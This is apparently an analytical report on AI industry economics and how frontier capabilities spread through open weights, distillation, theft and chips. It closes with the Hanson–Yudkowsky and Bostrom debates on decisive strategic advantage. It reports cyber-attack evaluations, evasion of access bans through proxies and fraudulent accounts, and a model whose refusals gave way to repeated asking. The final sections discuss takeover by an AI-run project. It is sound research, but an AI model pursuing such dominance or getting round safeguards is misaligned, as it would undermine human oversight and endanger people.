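Followers do face higher prices in the meantime. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Anthropic pays xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus capacity, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. xAI could afford the chips for a frontier developer but chose to rent some of them to Anthropic.

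### How many developers a market can support

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to many tasks, into three parts. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many customers it has. Fine-tuning for a particular use is a smaller fixed cost. Answering requests is a variable cost, and each request costs little. The average cost per request therefore falls as a developer gains customers, and it falls further because one model can serve programmers, hospitals and travel agents.

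A simple model from economics shows what fixed costs do to the number of sellers. Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on AI models, whatever the price, and each developer has to pay a fixed cost F every year. All models are equally good. Each of the n developers chooses how much to sell, knowing that a larger total supply lowers the price for everybody. In equilibrium, a fraction 1/n of the price is left over after variable costs. With two sellers half of revenue is left, and with four a quarter. The whole market then yields S/n towards fixed costs, and each developer gets S/n². Newcomers enter until this amount only just covers F:

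S/n² = F, so n = √(S/F)

If S is 400 and F is 25, four developers survive. Each takes in 100, spends 75 on running its model and has 25 left to cover its fixed cost. With a fifth developer, each would have only 400/5² = 16 left, and all five would lose money.

The square root means that the number of developers grows more slowly than the market. If S quadruples to 1,600, the number only doubles, to eight, because more rivals also mean thinner margins. If F quadruples as well, the number stays at four.

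In many industries F does rise with S. The economist John Sutton used the term endogenous sunk costs for spending that companies choose to make and cannot recover, such as advertising and research to make a product more attractive. The same improvement to a product earns more in a larger market, so companies there spend more on improvements. This competitive spending can absorb the extra revenue, so the number of leading companies need not increase however large the market becomes.

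Training compute fits this description well. OpenAI tripled its compute bill in 2026 because it expects a better model to win more revenue, not because of any technical minimum, and its competitors make the same calculation. If each developer's fixed cost stays at a constant fraction f of the market's revenue, the formula becomes n = 1/√f. The market then has room for two developers if f is 1/4, three if it is 1/9, four if it is 1/16 and ten if it is 1/100. On this reasoning, the forecast that AI revenue will become enormous is no reason to expect more frontier developers.

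How far the result applies depends on its assumptions, and several are doubtful for AI:

- **Pricing.** With three or four equal sellers, variable costs should take 67–75% of revenue. By the figures in Anthropic's stock-market filing, compute for serving customers took at most 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Other costs of sale would raise that number, but hardly to 67%. If sellers can keep a margin m regardless of how many they are, n = m × S/F. A margin of one half would then allow eight developers in the example instead of four.
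- **Capacity.** The opposite case is one where models are identical, customers switch for the smallest saving and every developer has chips to spare. Competition then drives the price down to the variable cost, a result economists call Bertrand competition. Nothing remains to pay for training, and in the long run only one developer can survive.
- **Funding.** The model requires each developer to cover its costs from customers. Investors have paid for years of losses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google and Meta can draw on advertising. More developers can stay in the race than customers would support, for as long as that money lasts.
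- **Equal costs.** A follower that reaches last year's capability pays a much smaller F, because the cost of a fixed capability falls so quickly.

The last exception explains much of the long tail of developers. Suppose followers serve a separate, cheaper market worth 40, and each needs only 0.1 a year. The formula then gives √400, or 20 followers, in addition to the four developers at the frontier.

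### Does the market tend towards monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply everyone at a lower cost than two or more could. High fixed costs and low variable costs push an industry in that direction. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, saw "a strong tendency towards market concentration" for this reason. At the time, GPT-4 had a clear lead, and OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on the same models, received 69% of spending on generative AI.

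When Korinek and Vipra revised the paper a little over a year later, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. OpenAI's best model still ranked first, but it would beat Google's in only about 55% of comparisons and fourth-placed Anthropic's in 58%. OpenAI had released seven updates in twenty months and cut the price of a given amount of output by 92%. Prices barely covered variable costs, which the two economists described as close to Bertrand competition. xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign of how open the market was to anyone willing to spend enough.

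*Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of the paper, still warns that the market could tip towards one or a few companies, and lists four ways this could happen. Better models attract users whose data improve the models further. Customers get used to one system and stay. A leader may use its AI to build the next generation sooner. Large technology companies that own both cloud services and a stake in a developer could deny others the inputs they need. Only the first two depend on customers, and all four could take effect later. Near-Bertrand pricing in 2024, with prices close to marginal cost, is also weaker evidence against concentration than it looks, because prices that don't cover training costs must eventually drive some sellers out.

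Later counts show that many developers have entered the market. Besides the rise to 47 language-model developers by April 2026, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports an increase in available text models from 22 to 453. Yet the same brief calls the market "highly oligopolistic". Among the risks it names for developers of foundation models is that accumulated learning could keep the leaders ahead. Both findings can be true because dozens of organisations can pay the fixed costs of a useful model, but few can pay those of the best one.

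Turnover at the top is also weak evidence on whether an outsider could reach the frontier. Anthropic briefly held first place on the user leaderboard in March 2024, Google displaced OpenAI in August of that year, and the lead was still changing hands within weeks in late 2026. Customers benefit from this rivalry, but it shows only that companies already at the frontier can overtake one another.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the fullest case against the monopoly forecast, replying to legal scholars who want to regulate AI developers like utilities. They argue that whether an industry is a natural monopoly depends on the size of the fixed cost relative to the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion, while serving OpenAI's users costs perhaps $5 billion a year, and the company expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. They conclude that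 an upfront cost of this size would not keep competitors out.

The comparison works for the cost of one model but not for the cost of staying at the frontier. OpenAI's compute bill for 2025, which excludes salaries, was $16 billion. Subtracting $5 billion for serving users leaves about $11 billion for training, research and other uses. Goldstein and Salib note that frontier developers make losses and attribute this to heavy investment in research and growth. In Sutton's terms, though, that investment is the fixed cost, because a developer that stopped making it would soon become a follower.

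Their second, stronger argument is that a company that spends heavily on the best model can charge monopoly prices only until a follower offers the same capability cheaply. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost just over $5 million. V3 performed far better than GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million to train. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now copy V3 without repeating DeepSeek's. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. A second line would still be wasteful at first, but within a few years the waste would be trivial and the first company would have a competitor.

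Goldstein and Salib reply that progress now comes from reinforcement learning on well-designed tasks rather than from users' conversations. This weakens the first of the feedback loops above and removes one advantage of having many customers. But data is still not cheap, and every purchase of training tasks adds to F. They also note that people prefer different models for different work, so several developers can keep customers even if one is better on average. This helps explain why Anthropic's margins are so far above those in the simple model.

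Goldstein and Salib expect only about four leading companies, with followers close behind, and they think this may be near the best arrangement for innovation. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work implies that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to push them but can still profit from what they invent. Goldstein and Salib advise governments to do nothing about market power for now. They argue that price and quality regulation would be especially harmful because nobody can predict which technical approach will succeed, and many companies need to try different approaches.

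Much of the dispute, then, is about how much power a few developers have over prices, more than about how many developers there are. Developers that follow the frontier at lower cost keep prices down, but they may also make frontier development harder to fund. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045 that each take in $10 trillion a year and keep a profit of 1%, or $100 billion. OpenAI planned to spend half that profit on compute in 2026. If companies have to pay for the next model from a profit that small, either frontier spending will stop growing long before 2045 or competition will have to be weaker than Goldstein and Salib imagine.

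Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect developers to escape thin margins by selling more than the model. A developer can build applications, place its own engineers inside a customer's business and make its products difficult to replace. Competition would then push the price of running a model towards its variable cost, while developers earned their profits elsewhere. Those profits could pay for frontier training, but a newcomer with an equally good model would find it harder to win customers.

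### Two variables and four markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, an analysis for European policymakers, Gahntz (2026) turns these disagreements into two questions: how interchangeable models will become, and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one. Combining the answers gives four possible markets.

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models interchangeable** | *Generic AI*: more companies catch up with the frontier, and applications earn the money | *Brent Crude AI*: a few very large companies sell much the same product |
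| **Models different** | *Specialized Frontiers*: separate leaders emerge in separate fields, helped by proprietary data | *Big AI*: each generation needs more compute, data and capital, and a few companies keep the profits |

In the entry model, F is the capital requirement, and interchangeability determines how much of its revenue a developer can keep. More companies can survive if their models differ, but a high capital requirement reduces their number. The combination of interchangeable models and high costs is the least stable, because developers can recover their spending only while capacity is scarce. Oil producers face the same problem when too many wells open at once.

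Late 2026 belongs in the right-hand column, because yearly compute bills are in the tens of billions. The evidence is mixed on which of the column's two rows applies. Frequent changes of leader suggest that models are interchangeable. But Anthropic's revenue is high relative to its serving costs, which suggests either that customers will pay for a particular model or that chips are too scarce for rivals to undercut it. Gahntz argues that only *Big AI* would justify the frontier developers' valuations. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four markets, since even cheap, interchangeable models need hardware.

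A move to the left-hand column would happen only if larger budgets stopped producing noticeably better models or if followers could get frontier capabilities without paying to develop them.

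## How capabilities leave the organisations that first develop them

A follower can get a capability without paying the full cost of developing it. It can download a model's weights, buy access to the model, train on its outputs, read the published research, hire people who worked on it, or steal the weights or methods. The leading developers and their governments can close some of these routes much more easily than others.

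### Released weights

Capabilities spread most fully when a developer releases a model's weights publicly. Anyone who downloads the weights can use all of the model's capabilities and train it further for other purposes. But the weights don't include the training data, the reinforcement-learning tasks or the lessons of failed experiments, so they are more useful for running the model than for building the next one.

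Transferring an open-weight model takes only as long as downloading it, though running a large one requires a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100s. But a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

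Low prices help these models spread. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran long simulated cyberattacks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. American companies also use Chinese weights, including prominent developers that have built products on them, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

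Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model, but it loses all of these options once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people with the weights can often undo it. AISI did not need to undo it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, because the model refused tasks only occasionally and complied when asked again a few times.

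Developers can stop capabilities from spreading through open models only before they publish the models, and some have changed their minds about publishing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but in April 2026 the company offered Muse Spark only as a service. Baidu, a Chinese search company, moved from closed to open models after the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

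### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI and AISI have both measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The blog post *How far behind are open models* also measures this lag, using 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capabilities, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
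| AISI, short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4–5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks, mid-2026 | nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average of the lags it calculated for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index, then the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one. The lag is the time from that date to the day in question.

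"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these samples. If it had needed a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In a longer test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model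 almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than another model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it came out, so AISI's headline range of 4–7 months understates how far V4-Pro lagged on this test.

AISI had found lags of 6–10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities and against assuming that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

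Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on important general benchmarks ten weeks after Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But Kimi K3 trailed those models in cyber tests. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on a 32-step cyber attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of them. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

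### Why the real gap may be larger

Benchmarks probably understate how far most open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The clearest evidence is that *How far behind are open models* finds a lag almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can't see the private questions, so they can't tune their models to them. The post speculates that the gap may be even larger in real work, because closed developers learn from many business customers and have less need to raise their benchmark scores.

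Epoch AI's index, like Raschka's measure, also leaves out the models that closed developers keep private.

These methods of measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones add a lag to the average only once an open-weight model has caught up. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores in January 2025, but that lag of 4.3 months became known only when R1 appeared. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the same index, and the 3.4-month estimate did not measure how long it would take to close that gap.

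Other errors can make the lag of open-weight models look longer than it is. People who run private tests often use these models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. On two of the private benchmarks, developers of closed models may have had some exposure to the questions. These problems could explain part of the difference between private and public tests, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

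An open-weight model can stay half a year behind and still become good enough for more and more jobs, so in practice its usefulness may matter more than its lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that made Anthropic rich.

### Buying access

A paying customer can use a new closed model on the day it comes out. The customer gets the model's answers but not its weights, and keeps access only as long as the seller agrees. Developers who are behind the leader can speed up their own research by having the leader's model write code and analyse experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

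Sellers can cut off access at short notice, at least in principle. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Chinese developers get around this through proxy services that resell access. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes middlemen who use hijacked identities to do this. They can open a new account when a seller bans an old one.

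### Distillation

Training data is the most valuable thing that leaks through paid access. A follower that buys a model's solution to a problem can train its own model to reproduce it without paying for the failed attempts of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

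A student model that is too small loses much of its teacher's ability. Epoch AI compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of R1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tasks their developers targeted than on others, and a follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

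Transferring abilities from one model to another can take modest amounts of data. R1's abilities passed to other models through about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic said in February 2026 that MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million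 messages in five months.

People disagree about how much distillation helps. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that a US official told Reuters large-scale distillation was the main reason for China's progress. In the same article, two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that illicit distillation contributed little, if anything, to that model.

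Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of capabilities. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, estimates that China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The two estimates are reasonably consistent, since a delay of three to six months corresponds to a compute saving of about 1.7 to 3 times at the growth rates used earlier for the lag formula.

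ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, provides a partial test. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that it would not use distillation, and acknowledged that this was making the company fall behind. He argued that copying could narrow the gap but would rarely let a company overtake the leader. ByteDance can afford this policy because it earns money elsewhere. One company's experience can't settle the size of the effect, but a founder has little reason to exaggerate how far his own policy sets the company back.

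The leading developers have begun to restrict distillation. Chinese companies had found a way to see the reasoning that is normally hidden in American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved to stop this after it was discovered in August. Anthropic also charges for requests even when its models refuse them as suspected distillation. It says these measures have cut the data collected by 90–99% so far, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue, but that the effect may not last. The reduction covers only the campaigns Anthropic can detect, and the measures don't undo what followers have already learned.

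Governments have fewer ways to restrict distillation because it is legal and common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that companies had built software to automate it. China's government encourages distillation in manufacturing, although its documents contain no instructions to copy American models. American officials have threatened sanctions over distillation they consider intellectual property theft.

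### Papers, people and theft

Developers who learn a method from published research still have to train their own model. Sometimes news that something works is enough to start others working on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers had reasoning models of their own. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained one of these, R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1.

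A follower that knew the leader's method perfectly would still lag behind. If a training run takes three months, a follower that starts on the day of the leader's release is at least three months late. In practice, it must also find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that other developers' discoveries save them only part of the work.

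Staff who change employer take knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. That knowledge can reach the new employer within weeks, but staff movement doesn't favour followers much. The richest developers hire from universities and poorer competitors, and researchers at the start of their careers earn around twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Leaders also read followers' papers and can inspect their open models. Epoch AI concludes that copying methods is unlikely to offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

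Theft can pass on a whole capability at once. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, would take a little over six hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on the internet about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. Once weights are public, the result is the same as an open-weight release. Stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, but they also help with later models. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

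A developer can make its weights harder to steal by limiting who can reach them and how fast data can leave its systems. Methods are harder to protect because hundreds of employees need to know them. It is unknown how much undetected theft contributes to followers' progress.

### Chips as a barrier

None of these routes gives a follower the chips it needs to train and serve models. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

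Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11% by power capacity but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalent share is closer to what matters for training. The power share overstates what Chinese developers can do, because Chinese chips do less computing with the same electricity.

The forecast puts China's share of power capacity at about 15% in 2031. World capacity would grow from roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370, and China's from about 3 to 55. Even if controls keep China's share low, it would have almost twice as much compute in 2031 as the whole world had in early 2026, at least when measured in gigawatts. By then, several Chinese companies might be able to afford to develop a capability that only an American company can afford today.

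Chinese developers can also get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services in other countries. Rental is hard to police because the chips never enter China and the customer may appear under another company's name. The US government announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026, but distillation weakens their effect by reducing the compute a follower needs.

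Chinese developers have trained strong models under these limits. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is just over a quarter of the compute used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months before Kimi K2.5, scored 150 with about eleven times the compute, though that compute estimate is speculative. Later in 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

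A tenfold gap in compute would mean a lag of about a year under the earlier formula. Most measured lags are shorter, but that doesn't show that the controls have failed. Developers short of chips also run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, so they earn less money for the next model. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI considers it unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is less sure about what follows, because China may eventually catch up in chip production.

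### Training across the internet

Another way around a shortage of large data centres is to combine chips in many places, but communication between them can be slow. In a common form of training, each group of chips processes its own batch of text, and all the groups average their adjustments to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one set of adjustments takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. If computing the step takes 40 seconds, the chips are idle for four-fifths of the time.

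DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces how often the sites must communicate. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same complete copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, for example for 500 steps.
3. Each site sends the total change in its parameters to the others.
4. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again from it.

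In the example, each site now computes for 20,000 seconds between transfers of 160 seconds, so transfers take less than 1% of the time. Compressing the changes shortens the transfers further. But the copies of the model diverge while the sites work separately, so their average improves less than it would if the sites exchanged changes constantly. Every site also needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out home computers for training models near the frontier.

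In late 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens with computers on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that is 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, one of the largest documented runs of this kind, finished in early 2026 with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 took about 44 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 1,000 times as much by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Decentralised runs would need three years of tenfold annual growth to reach the scale of Grok 4.

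Reinforcement learning suits this approach better. Most of the compute goes into attempts at tasks, and a distant site can run these on its own as long as it receives the latest weights from time to time and sends back the results. As developers shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, distance between sites should become less of an obstacle. Companies that already own or rent several data centres, including Chinese companies with chips in different countries, are most likely to benefit, while a group of volunteers would still lack the chips.

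### Holding back the strongest models

The leading developers now sell some capabilities only to selected users. Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos Preview to critical industry partners because of its cyber capabilities, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, which OpenAI reserves for GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model.

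Other models never go on sale. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", presented in May 2026, as unreleased. A developer may keep a model internal because it is dangerous, too expensive to serve or more valuable for the company's own research.

A follower can't distil a model it can't query, so restricting a model's release because of one capability also protects its others. The protection is incomplete when the company also sells a version with safeguards. Claude Fable, for example, offers much of the reasoning and coding ability of Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving models of this class. Capabilities that the safeguards block are harder to copy, which may partly explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyberattacks than on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models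 by a wide margin* also gives distillation as a possible explanation.

One company's restraint matters less if a competitor sells the same capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, and it became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not specific to one family of models.

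Open-weight models add a second limit, because they reach the restricted capability later and without the restrictions. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems, and by its figures they have less than a year. Defenders also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help fend off an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. It also reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but no open ones so far.

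### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries depend on paid access to advanced AI models, and that access can end quickly. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. Although Anthropic later resumed selling its best public models abroad, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode demonstrated a dependency that had previously been theoretical.

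Almost none of these countries can develop a frontier model domestically. The United States and China control about 90% of the compute for frontier AI, and Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute. The Europe 2031 forecast projects that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but that Europe's share will still be only slightly above 5%.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources with neighbours and build enough capacity to run models themselves. With their own data centres, they could fall back on open-weight models if a foreign supplier cut them off. They would be some months behind the public frontier, and further behind the models that leading developers reserve for selected customers or keep to themselves. The fallback also depends on the decisions of foreign governments.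 The strongest open weights come from China, whose government may restrict future releases, and the US government may press its allies not to use Chinese models. But neither government can take back weights that a country has already downloaded.

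## Whether a lead of a few months can become a lasting one

An open-weight model four months behind the leader's model is a reasonable substitute for it as long as four months bring only modest progress. If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the substitute gets worse. The leader's advantage in capability depends on its lead time multiplied by its pace of progress, so the advantage can grow a great deal without the lead getting longer.

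### Lead time multiplied by pace

Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, doubles every four months. A leader four months ahead is then one doubling ahead, which is a factor of 2. If AI systems speed up the leader's research so much that its pace quadruples, capability doubles every month. The same four months are now worth four doublings, or a factor of 16. In general,

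advantage = 2^(lead × pace / 4)

where the lead is in months and the pace is a multiple of the old one.

| Lead | Old pace | Twice the pace | Four times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |

Frontier developers are often only weeks apart, and estimates of how far followers lag run up to nine months. The factors apply only to task length, so a system that can handle tasks sixteen times as long isn't necessarily worth sixteen times as much to a customer or an army.

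The gap widens while only the leader has the faster research. Suppose the leader's capability starts doubling every month on 1 January, and the follower, one doubling behind, reaches the same stage on 1 May. By then the leader is four doublings ahead. If the follower now speeds up just as much, the gap stays at a factor of 16. If the follower keeps doubling only every four months, it is ten doublings behind by the end of the year, a factor of about 1,000. But if the leader reaches a limit, a follower four months behind reaches the same limit four months later and the advantage is gone.

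A faster pace therefore makes a lead bigger but not permanent. To hold it, the leader has to keep accelerating or use its advantage against its rivals, for instance by winning their customers or outbidding them for chips. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that sustains itself because the company reinvests what its better systems earn in building still better ones.

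### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

The argument goes back at least to late 2008, when Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, later collected the posts by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues in an e-book.

Hanson reasoned from earlier jumps in economic growth rates. The first farmers and the first industrial countries did well, but others traded with and copied them, so the gains spread. He expected AI to improve through a growing stock of knowledge and many small advances rather than one brilliant design. Firms would specialise, sell to one another and borrow each other's ideas, so the whole economy might speed up enormously without any single firm getting far ahead.

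Yudkowsky thought that the design of a mind mattered more. Human brains differ fairly little from those of chimpanzees, yet humans can do vastly more. An AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, which no farm or factory could do. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission and grows by itself if each causes slightly more. He also expected AIs of different designs to have trouble using parts of each other's minds, so copying would do little to help those behind. One project, perhaps a small one, could then pull away from the others within weeks or even hours.

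Up to 2026, AI has developed more as Hanson expected than as Yudkowsky did. The frontier systems come from companies that spend billions and sell access to one another, and their methods leak. Distillation passes abilities between models of different designs, which Yudkowsky had thought would be hard. Patel and Han's finding that better data brought most of the progress in pretraining also fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, and that approach did not lead to today's systems. Companies now train one general model for most kinds of work, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning became general earlier and faster than he had argued. They also disagreed about what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, and there was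 hardly any evidence on that question until about 2025.

### Decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a project gets one depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In twentieth-century races for strategic technologies, the second country was typically a few months to a few years behind. The first project will probably finish before another begins if the takeoff lasts days, but many projects will go through it side by side if it lasts decades. Bostrom thought either outcome possible for a takeoff of months or years.

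Bostrom left open how large the winning project would be. A small group might win if only one insight was missing, while an approach that needed huge resources would favour big companies and states. Governments could also notice a big project and take control of it. Frontier AI has needed huge resources so far, and the leading companies are publicly known. Bostrom added that human organisations become unwieldy as they grow and have trouble keeping secrets, because their members have aims of their own. A project run by AI systems with a common goal might avoid both problems.

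Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could come to dominate even if, as Hanson and others expected, progress is gradual and spread across many projects. If AI speeds up technological progress 10- to 100-fold, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years is worth 30 years at the old pace. Judging by history, he thought that was enough for one country to dominate others. The argument fails if ideas also leak ten or more times as fast.

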